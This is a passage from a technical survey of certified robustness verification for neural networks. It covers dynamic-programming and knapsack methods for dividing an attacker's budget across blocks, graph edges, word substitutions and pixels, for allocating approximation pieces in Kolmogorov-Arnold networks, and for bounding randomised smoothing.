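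At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if every timeout was on a robust image, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. The competition took 60 problems from these six networks, weighted towards the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

Soundness also depends on the software. The organisers counted incorrect answers from eight of the thirteen tools, including one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all the incorrect answers were false proofs of robustness. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

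## How can a budget recursion be used inside neural network verification?

A neural network mixes its inputs, so the recursion cannot process pixels or words one at a time. It can still work on a network that scores separate parts of the input and adds the scores, with each part as one item. It can also work on a linear lower bound on the margin, because a linear function is separable.

### Networks that add up the scores of separate blocks

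Some networks cut the input into blocks, such as the frames of a video or the patches of an image, score each block and add the results. The margin is then

$$F(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} f_b(x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is block $b$ and each $f_b$ may be a deep network. A verifier therefore has to bound the worst case of each term. Let $L_b(q)$ be a certified lower bound on $f_b$ when the attacker spends at most $q$ grid steps on block $b$. The recursion with one free step per item can use $L_b$ in place of the exact worst case.

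A bound that holds for one allowance also holds for any smaller one, so each table entry can use the best bound the verifier found for its allowance or any larger one.

Suppose an image has three patches, each contributing 2 to the margin, and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1.0. With a grid step of 0.25, the verifier might return these bounds:

| Patch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
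| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If every patch could use the whole budget, the bound would be −0.3, which is too low to certify the image. The recursion instead divides six steps among the three patches, with at least one for each. The most damaging split puts four steps on patch 1 and one on each of the others, for a bound of −1.5 + 1.9 + 1.7 = 2.1, so the image is robust.

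Nearly all the computation goes into the verifier. It runs $B \cdot P$ times for each rival class, where $P$ is the number of steps in the budget. For ten video frames, 20 steps and nine rivals, that is 1,800 runs, or half an hour at one second each. Filling the tables afterwards takes about 17,000 additions.

A faster option is to compute one linear bound per block at the largest allowance and reuse it for the smaller ones. Each block's loss is then proportional to the budget it receives, so under ℓ1 the worst split gives the whole budget to the block with the steepest slope, and no table is needed. But this gives up the tighter bounds that the verifier can compute at small allowances, where fewer of a block's neurons are unstable.

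The errors in the separate bounds add up. If each of ten blocks has a bound that is 0.1 too low, the total is 1.0 too low, and a finer grid does not reduce this error.

Overlapping blocks are a more serious problem because they can make the method unsound. If a pixel belongs to four patches, changing it uses the attacker's budget only once, but the table counts the change four times and may miss the attack. Multiplying the total budget by the largest number of patches that share a pixel restores soundness but loosens the bound. For ℓ2 and other ℓp norms with finite p, the table adds p-th powers, so the factor applies to $\epsilon^p$. Scaling the budget does not help if the network mixes the blocks before scoring them, as a transformer does.

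### Two digits and one budget

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem of this kind. A classifier reads two handwritten digits, and an attacker divides a total budget between the two images to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum.

The general method lets the values in each layer violate the network's equations, but multiplies each violation by an adjustable weight and adds the result to the quantity the attacker maximises. The violations are zero whenever the network runs, so any choice of weights gives a valid upper bound on the damage. The method improves the weights step by step and can stop at any time.

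The paper says that this framework can encode the digit problem, but it omits the details and mentions no dynamic programme for it. Dvijotham and colleagues tested one random pair of images on a network trained to resist attacks, and found that the bound was close to the largest error an attack achieved.

A budget split solves the same problem without a grid. For each image and each wrong digit, a verifier finds the largest budget at which it can still rule that digit out. Suppose the true digits are 3 and 5 and the total budget is 0.2. The verifier rules out reading the 3 as an 8 up to a budget of 0.10, and reading the 5 as a 6 up to 0.12. Even at the full budget of 0.2, it rules out every other error that would raise the sum. Either of the two remaining errors could occur alone, but together they need more than 0.22, which exceeds the total budget. The sum can therefore rise by at most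 5, whereas giving each image the full budget would allow a rise of 6.

This takes 18 searches, one for each pair of image and wrong digit. A binary search over 100 budget levels needs about seven verifier runs, so the 18 searches need about 126 runs in total.

### Edge changes in a graph

Graph convolutional networks classify graphs, such as molecules, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or remove edges. Jin, Shi and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, certify such networks when the attacker can change only a limited number of edges at each node and in the whole graph.

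The network has one hidden layer and combines the nodes' outputs in a weighted sum whose weights do not depend on the edges. Node $i$'s contribution to the margin therefore depends only on the edges leaving node $i$. In a directed graph, each edge leaves exactly one node, so the nodes are separate blocks.

Let $a_i(k)$ be the lowest contribution of node $i$ after exactly $k$ edge changes, and let $s_i(j)$ be the lowest sum for the first $i$ nodes after $j$ changes. Then

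$$s_i(j) = \min_{0 \le k \le \delta_l} \big[\, s_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \,\big],$$

where $\delta_l$ is the limit per node. The worst-case margin is the smallest entry in the last row, up to the limit for the whole graph. Edge changes come in whole numbers, so there is no rounding and the answer is exact.

The next example shows why the table is necessary. The attacker may make two changes at each node and three in total.

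| Node | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.35 |

The original margin is 2.5. An attacker who always makes the most damaging next change picks one at node 1 and then two at node 3, leaving a margin of 0.75. The best attack makes two changes at node 2 and one at node 1, lowering the margin to −0.1. The first change at node 2 has little effect alone, as can happen when a ReLU turns on only after the second. A verifier that sorted single changes by their damage would therefore wrongly certify this graph.

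For $n$ nodes and a total limit of $2\delta_g$ directed changes, filling the table takes time proportional to $n\,\delta_g\,\delta_l$. Computing the $a_i(k)$ can take far longer. Sorting is enough if the hidden layer is linear, but with a nonlinear activation, Jin and colleagues enumerate the possible sets of changes at each node. The number of sets of three changes per node grows from 4,495 in a graph of 32 nodes to about 166 million in a graph of 1,000. For ReLU networks, they therefore also develop a convex lower bound that avoids the enumeration.

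Undirected graphs cause a second difficulty, because an edge between two nodes appears in both nodes' lists. The total limit of $2\delta_g$ already allows for this double counting, but the table can still include cases where an edge is changed in one list and unchanged in the other, which is impossible in an undirected graph. Including these cases makes the bound looser, but it remains valid.

To tighten the bound, Jin and colleagues add a penalty for every mismatch between the two lists. A genuine undirected attack has no mismatches and incurs no penalty, so the bound is valid whatever the penalties are. The penalties also split into a separate sum for each node, so the same table finds the worst case each time the method adjusts them. The bound can still be somewhat loose even with the best penalties. In their experiments, the certificates were often close to the best attacks they found.

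A limit on the number of edges may describe the attacker poorly. Jin, Yu and Zhang object in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* that edge counts ignore structure such as isomorphism. Renumbering a graph's nodes leaves its structure unchanged, but an edge-by-edge comparison can count many differences.

### Word substitutions after linear bounding

When a network does not split into blocks, a verifier can first compute a linear lower bound on the margin and then minimise it over the attacker's choices. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that derives such bounds automatically for almost any network architecture. One application is sentiment classification, where the attacker may replace up to $\delta$ words of a text with synonyms.

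The network represents each word $w$ as a list of numbers $e(w)$, called an embedding. The linear bound has the form

$$m \;\ge\; c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot e(\hat w_i),$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the word in position $i$ after the attack. Each term depends on one word, so the bound is separable. Let $G_{i,j}$ be its lowest value over the first $i$ words when the attacker has replaced $j$ of them. Then

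$$G_{i,j} = \min\Big( G_{i-1,j} + g_i \cdot e(w_i),\;\; G_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w' \in S(w_i)} g_i \cdot e(w') \Big),$$

where $S(w_i)$ is the list of permitted synonyms for the original word $w_i$. The certified lower bound is the smallest of $G_{n,0}, \dots, G_{n,\delta}$.

Xu and colleagues fill this table, but sorting the losses gives the same result, because every replacement counts as one. Suppose $c = -0.8$ and the text has four words that matter:

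| Word | Original term | Term with the worst synonym | Loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| truly | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| great | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| fun | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Without an attack, the bound is 1.6. An attacker allowed two replacements changes "great" and "fun", which lowers the bound to 0.1. This is still positive, so it certifies the text. Ignoring the limit and letting all four words change would lower the bound to −0.5.

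A table is necessary when replacements have different prices, as in the last column. With a price limit of 4, taking the largest losses first selects "great" and "film", for a loss of 1.0. Replacing "truly" and "fun" has the same total price but causes a loss of 1.1. If both the number of replacements and their total price are limited, the table needs a column for every combination of count and price. For 32 words, six replacements and a price limit of 20, the table has only 4,704 entries.

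A second limit can sometimes be handled without a table. Suppose each replacement counts as one and the attacker may change at most two words per sentence and six in the whole text. Choosing up to six words in order from the sorted list, skipping any whose sentence already has two changes, gives the exact minimum of the linear bound. The graph problem needs its table because the loss from several changes at one node is not the sum of their separate losses.

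### What the word limit adds in practice

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of network on SST-2, a collection of film review sentences. Each word's synonyms came from its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and a language model removed those that made the sentence too unlikely. The guarantee covers only substitutions from these lists. The next table gives the percentage of test sentences that a transformer classified correctly and the method certified.

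| Training | Verification | No changes | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Linear bounds | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Certified, 6 words | Intervals, then linear bounds | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Certified, 1 word, limit used throughout | Intervals, then linear bounds | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 |

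For the ordinary transformer, accounting for the limit on word replacements makes a large difference. The interval method assumes every word can change at once, so it certifies almost nothing even when the limit is one replacement.

Certified training removes most of this advantage. In the third row, the results are the same for one word as for six because the last stage of training used intervals alone, which prepared the network for changes to every word. The network in the fourth row trained with the one-word limit throughout, but it did slightly worse even against one replacement. An otherwise similar network that finished its training with intervals reached 77.3%.

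The linear bounds can also be too loose for the limit to matter. On an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, they certified no sentences against a single replacement.

The ranges of the hidden neurons are another source of looseness. In the second row of the table, the method computes these ranges with linear bounds that respect the word limit. In the last two rows, it computes them with intervals and applies the limit only when minimising the final linear function. This has the same weakness as enclosing an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball in a box and using the correct norm only at the end.

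### A few pixels anywhere in an image

Under an ℓ0 budget of $t$ pixels, the minimum of a linear function is again its original value minus the $t$ largest losses. Dvijotham and colleagues had already given a similar rule for inputs with at most $k$ non-zero features.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain this rule geometrically in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. The ℓ0 ball is not convex, because the midpoint between two images that each change a different pixel differs from the original in two pixels. Its convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so taking the $t$ largest losses gives the best bound on that function that any convex description of the attacks could give.

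They also describe the hull exactly. It is the set of images whose pixels all stay within their ranges and whose pixel changes add up to at most $t$, where each change is measured as a fraction of the distance the pixel can move in that direction.

Dropping the condition on the ranges leaves a region shaped like an ℓ1 ball. In high dimensions, this region has almost the same volume as the hull but gives much worse bounds. One of their examples is the function $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$ at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where the attacker may change two of the values, each to anything between −1 and 1. The function starts at 3.95, and changing $y_1$, $y_2$ or $y_3$ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

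| Region | Loss the attacker can cause | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the ℓ0 ball | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| Whole box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| ℓ1-like region | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The ℓ1-like region lets the attacker use both changes on the third input and push it far outside its range. Such points take up little volume, but they can still loosen the bound because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. In the experiments, even the box gave better results than this region when the attacker could change more than four pixels. Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier interval method for text, which moves a single word's embedding $\delta$ times as far as a real synonym would.

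For colour images, the attacker changes all three channels of a pixel together, so the method adds the three channels' losses before sorting. The bound is still exact for a linear function and takes about as long to compute as the ordinary box bound.

A loose linear function gives a loose bound even when it is minimised exactly. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen first used the bound alone against attackers who could change any one pixel. It certified 94 of the 97 robust images on one network for handwritten digits, but none of the 94 robust images on the largest digit network. It also certified none on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

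The bound is more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for ℓ0 attacks. A digit image has 784 pixels and about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check separately. CoVerD instead uses larger sets of up to 200 pixels, chosen so that every set of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one of them. It runs a fast verifier to check whether the image is robust when all the pixels in a large set may change, and splits the set if the check fails.

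That check is stricter than necessary, because the attacker can change only $t$ of those pixels. The new bound lets the fast verifier use this limit and certify larger sets, so CoVerD needs fewer of them. On the hardest benchmarks, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower on problems that both versions solved within minutes.

### String edits in a recurrent network

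Inserting or deleting a character shifts everything after it, so a linear bound with one term per position no longer describes the attack well. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni studied string edits in LSTMs in 2021. Recurrent networks process text in order and summarise it in a hidden state, which allows a different kind of dynamic programming table.

The entry for position $i$ and $j$ edits can be a box that contains every hidden state the network could have after the first $i$ original characters and $j$ edits. Four kinds of step lead into it:

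- From position $i-1$ with $j$ edits, the network reads the original character.
- From position $i-1$ with $j-1$ edits, it reads a substitute.
- From position $i-1$ with $j-1$ edits, it reads nothing, because the attacker has deleted the character.
- From position $i$ with $j-1$ edits, it reads an inserted character.

Interval propagation bounds the result of each step, and the new entry is the smallest box that contains all of these bounds. The certified lower bound is the lowest margin over the boxes in the last row.

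A text of 100 characters with up to three edits needs about 400 boxes, while there are about 2.5 billion ways to substitute exactly three letters when each has 25 alternatives. The score does not have to be separable, because the table stores sets of hidden states instead of a single best value. However, each box also contains states that no edited text produces, and every later step can enlarge this error.

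### Recursions over time and over layers

Dynamic programming in verification can also do things other than divide a budget. Dvijotham and colleagues used it to bound how often a classifier's prediction can switch over time. The classifier predicted whether a GitHub project would reach more than 40 commits within 250 days, and updated its prediction as new data arrived. The attacker could change the input features by up to 3% at every time step.

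The dual method first finds the set $R_t$ of classes that it cannot rule out at time $t$. The dynamic programme then chooses one class from each set to maximise the number of switches. If $S_t(c)$ is the largest number of switches up to time $t$ that ends in class $c$, the recursion can be written as

$$S_t(c) = \max_{c' \in R_{t-1}} \big( S_{t-1}(c') + [\,c \ne c'\,] \big), \qquad c \in R_t,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sets on five days are {yes}, {yes, no}, {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}. The sequence yes, no, yes, no, yes has four switches, which is the maximum.

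The 3% limit resets at every step, so the attacker never has to save any of it for later steps, and the table does not record how much the attacker has used. The bound is loose only to the extent that the sets $R_t$ contain classes the attacker cannot reach. On average over 100 projects, early predictions, made when the classifier had little information, were easy to attack.

A total budget for the whole period would need one more index, so the table would be indexed by the day, the current class and the number of budget steps used. Changing a day's prediction would use an amount of budget equal to that day's certified radius, rounded down to the grid. For 250 days, two classes and 100 steps, the table would have about 50,000 entries.

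BNN-DP, a 2023 method for Bayesian neural networks, which have random weights, runs its dynamic programme over the network's layers. The recursion does not divide the attacker's limit, which only determines the set of possible inputs.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act through rewards, seems a natural place for a budget recursion over time. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, consider an attacker who alters what an agent observes at each of $T$ steps, subject to a total budget

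$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon.$$

Their certificate does not use a budget recursion. They add Gaussian noise to the agent's observations and replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set of probability distributions close to the unattacked one. Solving a convex problem with two variables then gives a lower bound on a risk-averse measure of the total reward. The method estimates this bound from sampled runs, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability.

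Li and colleagues relate the budget to the distance between distributions by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They argue that this perturbation affects everything that follows, and they cite earlier work that reduces attacks on a noisy agent to attacks that use the whole budget at the first step.

A recursion could divide the budget among the time steps directly, but it would need a table entry for every combination of environment state, budget level and time step, because an attack changes the agent's actions and therefore the states it reaches later. Such a table is practical for a small finite problem, but not for Lunar Lander, one of the test environments, where positions and velocities vary continuously.

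## How does a knapsack decide where a network's approximation should be most precise?

A verifier also has limited computation, and solving a knapsack problem can determine where to use it. Many networks contain smooth curves that standard mixed-integer solvers cannot handle exactly, so a verifier may replace each curve with straight-line pieces. More pieces make the approximation more accurate but slow the solver down. In *Optimal Abstractions for Verifying Properties of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) fix the total number of pieces and use a multiple-choice knapsack to divide them among the curves.

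The knapsack's budget is the number of pieces in the approximation. The perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the input, is used only at the end, to set the range of inputs that the solver has to cover.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In an ordinary network, training adjusts the weights and leaves the nonlinear function alone. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own function of one variable, training shapes these functions, and the neurons only add:

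$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i).$$

Liu and colleagues introduced the modern multilayer form of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025). Its curves were B-splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Other versions use Chebyshev polynomials, Gaussian bumps, or sines and cosines.

A KAN with one layer has a separable score, so the table over the attacker's budget applies directly. A second layer breaks this separability, as it does in an ordinary network. For example, a two-layer KAN can compute the product $x_1 x_2$, which is not separable, by computing $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ in the first layer and returning $\tfrac12 h_1^2 - \tfrac12 h_2$ in the second.

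Interval propagation still works. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) bounds a KAN layer by finding the lowest and highest value of each curve over its input range, then adding up the lowest values and the highest values separately. If both inputs of the multiplying network lie between −1 and 1, this gives an output range of [−1, 2], but the true range is [−1, 1]. The upper end combines $h_1 = 2$, which requires both inputs to be 1, with $h_2 = 0$, which requires both to be 0. A mixed-integer solver rules out such impossible combinations, but it needs straight-line pieces in place of the curves.

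### Bellman's table for a single curve

Richard Bellman published a dynamic programme for fitting line segments to a curve in 1961. It works on a grid of input values. Let $e(i,j)$ be the largest gap, over the grid points from $i$ to $j$, between the curve and a single line. Let $E_q(j)$ be the smallest possible error when $q$ pieces cover the curve up to point $j$. Then $E_1(j) = e(0,j)$ and

$$E_q(j) = \min_{i<j}\, \max\big(E_{q-1}(i),\; e(i,j)\big).$$

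The recursion takes a maximum where the knapsack takes a sum, because each input falls on only one piece.

For example, a curve that is 0 up to $z = 2$ and $(z-2)^2$ after that has values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 at the grid points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it is approximated by two line segments of equal width, each joining two points on the curve, the segments meet at $z = 2$ and the largest error at any grid point is 1, at $z = 3$. The table puts the breakpoint at $z = 3$ instead, which lowers the largest grid-point error to 0.67.

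A single run gives the best error for every number of pieces up to the chosen maximum. These are the options the knapsack needs.

### How local errors reach the output

Suppose an approximation $\hat\psi$ is within $e$ of the true curve $\psi$, whose slope is never steeper than $L$. If earlier approximations have already shifted the curve's input from $z$ to $\hat z$, then

$$|\psi(z) - \hat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; |\psi(z) - \psi(\hat z)| + |\psi(\hat z) - \hat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; L\,|z - \hat z| + e.$$

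Schwartz and colleagues apply this layer by layer and get a weighted sum of the local errors:

$$|y - \hat y| \;\le\; \sum_u \lambda_u e_u.$$

The weight $\lambda_u$ of curve $u$ is a sum over all paths from the curve to the output, where each path contributes the product of the steepest slopes of the later curves along it. A curve in the last layer has weight 1. There can be many paths, but one backward pass through the network computes all the weights, because curves that feed the same neuron share a weight.

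### Six pieces for two curves

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and two curves in a row:

$$z = \psi_A(x) = x^2, \qquad y = \psi_B(z) = 7z + \tfrac12 z^2.$$

The slope of B reaches 8, so A has weight 8 and B has weight 1. Pieces of equal length are best for quadratic curves. If each piece is a straight line between two points on the curve, $q$ pieces leave an error of $0.25/q^2$ for A and $0.125/q^2$ for B.

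| Pieces for A and B | Error of A × 8 | Error of B × 1 | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.222 | 0.014 | 0.236 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 0.508 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.000 | 0.005 | 2.005 |

The best split gives four pieces to A and two to B, and its bound is a third lower than the bound from an even split of three each. Without the weights, the even split would look best.

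For more curves, let $M_i(w)$ be the lowest weighted error of the first $i$ curves when they share at most $w$ pieces. Then

$$M_i(w) = \min_q \big[\, \lambda_i e_i(q) + M_{i-1}(w - q) \,\big].$$

Each curve is a group in a multiple-choice knapsack, and each possible number of pieces for that curve is an option. Schwartz and colleagues prove that filling the dynamic programming table takes $O(WNk)$ time for $W$ pieces in total, $N$ curves and $k$ options per curve. The table needs no rounding because pieces come in whole numbers, and the running time is polynomial because $W$ never needs to exceed $kN$.

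The first version of the paper instead fixed the total error and minimised the number of pieces. Errors are real numbers, so that version has to round them to a grid. Coarse rounding could produce a poor allocation, but the bound would still be valid provided the solver receives each curve's actual error.

Adding pieces one at a time, each where it helps most, can fail here, as it did for edge changes in a graph. For example, when the pieces join points on the curve of one full sine wave, the error is 1 with one piece, still 1 with two, and about 0.21 with three.

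### What the solver receives

The solver treats each curve as $\hat\psi(z) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be anything from $-e$ to $e$. A continuous piecewise linear function is a sum of ReLUs, so the methods for ReLU networks carry over. With two pieces, curve B becomes

$$\hat\psi_B(z) = 3.625 - 7.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - z) + 7.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5).$$

Each ReLU adds a binary variable, so each piece of the approximation takes a lot of computation. The solver then finds the lowest and highest output over the allowed inputs.

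In the example, the true output range is [0, 7.5]. The solver's range is 7.94 wide with the even split and 7.80 wide with the best one. The knapsack removes a third of the excess, but the total width falls by only 2%.

The error terms also stay the same size when the attacker's budget shrinks. If the input is exactly 0.5, the output has a single value, but the solver's range is still 0.29 wide. When the input can move by 0.1, the true width is 1.45 and the solver gives 1.74. When it can move by 0.01, the true width is 0.145 and the solver gives 0.43, about three times the true width. The verifier could fit new pieces to the narrower range each curve can reach, but it would have to repeat the fitting for every input.

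### Widths and times

The first version of the paper tested 65 networks on function fitting, a heat equation, weather forecasting and predicting the knee angle of people with artificial legs. The attacker could change every input by up to a given radius, which ranged from 0.05 to 1. The next table gives average output widths, with times in brackets. "Uniform" means the same number of pieces for every curve. The last two columns are for ordinary networks of similar accuracy, verified with the Gurobi mixed-integer solver and with the linear-bound software of Xu and colleagues.

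| Task | KAN, knapsack | KAN, uniform | Ordinary, mixed-integer | Ordinary, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function, 1 input | 1.03 (4.6 s) | 1.05 (0.4 s) | 1.10 (0.2 s) | 5.43 (0.4 s) |
| Product of 2 inputs | 0.50 (5.8 s) | 0.52 (0.5 s) | 0.52 (0.02 s) | 0.57 (0.2 s) |
| Exponential, 100 inputs | 0.84 (57 s) | 0.88 (3.2 s) | 888 (301 s) | 254 (5.3 s) |
| Heat equation | 1.75 (9.1 s) | 1.81 (0.8 s) | 0.33 (3.7 s) | 1.04 (0.4 s) |
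| Knee angle, 50 inputs | 10.22 (485 s) | 10.65 (266 s) | 1.29 (1.8 s) | 2.94 (0.2 s) |
| Weather, 168 inputs | 7.08 (745 s) | 7.08 (288 s) | 2.63 (7.5 s) | 5.40 (0.2 s) |

The knapsack gave a narrower range than uniform allocation on 59 of the 65 networks, but its average gain was below 5% on every task. The solver could stop once it was within 15% or 20% of the optimum, so some of these differences may only reflect where the solver stopped. The knapsack version took between 1.8 and 18 times as long as uniform allocation. A user who verifies many inputs on the same network can reuse the allocation, which spreads the extra time across those inputs.

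On the two real-world tasks, the ordinary networks had much narrower ranges and took seconds to verify. The KAN's large advantage on the 100-input function is partly due to a time limit. The mixed-integer solver took 301 seconds, about twice the 150 seconds allowed for networks of that size, so it probably ran out of time on both the minimum and the maximum.

The revised version extends the method to ordinary networks with smooth activation functions. Its abstract describes the bounds as "consistently of smaller width" than those from uniform allocation, in roughly the same total time. In the detailed results, however, the knapsack's ranges were wider than the uniform ones on the product and the knee angle. There was no gain on the Bessel function, because its network has only one curve and there is nothing to divide. On most tasks the widths hardly fell when the input radius went from 0.1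 to 0.01, as one would expect if the error terms made up most of the width.

The knapsack minimises the weighted error bound, not the width of the solver's range, so its optimal allocation can give a wider range than a uniform one. The weights are calculated as if every later curve were at its steepest and no errors cancelled. Suppose a curve feeds two others with slopes 8 and −8, and the network adds their outputs. An error in the first curve cancels completely, but its weight is 16, so the knapsack wastes pieces on it. In deep networks, the products of slopes can exaggerate the importance of early curves even more. The solver's range remains valid even when the weights are loose, because the solver uses only the local errors.

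The revised experiments also solved the allocation with an integer programme instead of the dynamic programme. Both find the same minimum if run to completion, so the widths are still informative, but the running times do not test the $O(WNk)$ algorithm.

Schwartz and colleagues also used the method to measure sensitivity, by comparing two copies of a network whose inputs differ by 0.01 in one feature. They report that the weather forecast could change by up to 8.6 °C and the knee angle by up to 23.8°. These are upper bounds, and each copy has its own error terms, so the solver can find a large difference even when both inputs are the same.

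### Errors between the grid points

Bellman's table measures errors only at grid points. In the earlier example, three pieces with breakpoints at 2 and 3 match the curve at all five grid points, so the error in the table is zero. But at $z = 2.5$, the curve is at 0.25 and the line is at 0.5. A solver given $e = 0$ would produce a false proof that the output there is 0.5.

Schwartz and colleagues prove that if the grid spacing is $\Delta$, the true error is at most the grid error plus $(c + s)\Delta$, where $c$ is the steepest slope of the pieces and $s$ is the steepest slope of the curve. In the example, this correction is $(3 + 4) \times 1 = 7$, which is valid but far above the real gap of 0.25.

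The paper's experiments used 1,000 grid points per curve and left the correction out, so the reported ranges are not sound. The true output could lie slightly outside them. The omitted error is probably small. For a curve whose second derivative is at most $M$ in size, a standard interpolation argument shows that the error between grid points exceeds the grid error by at most $M\Delta^2/8$, as long as the breakpoints are on the grid. With a spacing of 0.004, this bound is 0.000004 for the example curve, compared with 0.028 from the paper's formula. Adding either correction to every error term before running the solver would make the ranges sound, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic.

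Kern, Antal and colleagues, in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, build this protection into linear bounds. Their method chooses a slope, then shifts the line until it is entirely below or entirely above the curve over the range. It needs only a limit on the curve's slope or a list of its critical points. They report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

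### Other certificates for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

*Training and Verifying robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber) uses the network's B-splines to estimate how fast its output can change near each input, and trains the network to keep this rate low. The estimate can guide training but can't serve as a certificate, which needs a proven upper limit. The paper also proposes a verification method based on algebraic geometry, since B-spline curves are made of polynomials.

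Researchers in control theory use KANs for barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that is at most 0 on every starting state, positive on every unsafe state, and decreasing as the system moves, so the system can never become unsafe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues build such functions from sines and cosines in *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*. *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes a tool that trains a controller and its certificate as KANs. The tool removes unimportant connections, replaces the remaining curves with short formulas, and checks the result with an SMT solver. The proof covers the simplified controller, so an engineer has to deploy that version.

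For image classifiers, Meymani and Razavi-Far trained three KAN designs with interval propagation but reported certified results only for randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the best design had a certified accuracy of 79.78% at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 and a mean certified radius of 1.18. They tested only 64 copies of each image, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if the classifier gives all 64 copies the same label, the radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.32. The mean radius of 1.18 is therefore an estimate and not a certificate, because 64 samples cannot establish that the classifier errs on fewer than about one noisy copy in 800,000, as that radius would require.

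## How does a fractional knapsack certify a randomly smoothed model?

Randomised smoothing can certify a model using only the model's average output on noisy copies of the input and the known distribution of the noise. Because the proof doesn't examine weights or neurons, the model can be far too large for the verifiers in the earlier sections.

Let $f$ be the original model, with outputs between 0 and 1, and let $p(z|x)$ be the probability that the noise turns the input $x$ into $z$. The smoothed model is

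$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \sum_z f(z)\,p(z|x).$$

Suppose the average at $x$ is $g(x) = p_A$. Certifying the model requires finding how low $g$ can fall at a changed input $x_{adv}$. If $f$ is the probability of the correct class, the prediction holds as long as $g$ stays above one half. Other applications use a different threshold $\tau$.

### Noisy inputs as items

The certificate treats $f$ as unknown and computes the lowest possible average at $x_{adv}$ over all functions with outputs between 0 and 1 whose average at $x$ is $p_A$. Since $f$ is one of these functions, this lowest average is a lower bound on $g(x_{adv})$.

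This search is a fractional knapsack. Each noisy input $z$ is an item with weight $p(z|x)$ and value $p(z|x_{adv})$, and $f(z)$ is the fraction of it packed. The total weight must equal $p_A$, and the aim is to minimize the total value.

For example, suppose a review is the single word "good" and the vocabulary has three words. The noise keeps the word with probability 0.8 and replaces it with each of the other two words with probability 0.1. The attacker changes "good" to "bad".

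| Noisy input | Weight (probability from "good") | Value (probability from "bad") | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| fine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

If $p_A = 0.95$, the lowest-value packing takes all of "good" and "fine" and half of "bad". Its value is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the smoothed model still classifies the review as positive after the attack. If $p_A = 0.9$, the packing includes only "good" and "fine", and the resulting bound of 0.2 is too low to certify the prediction.

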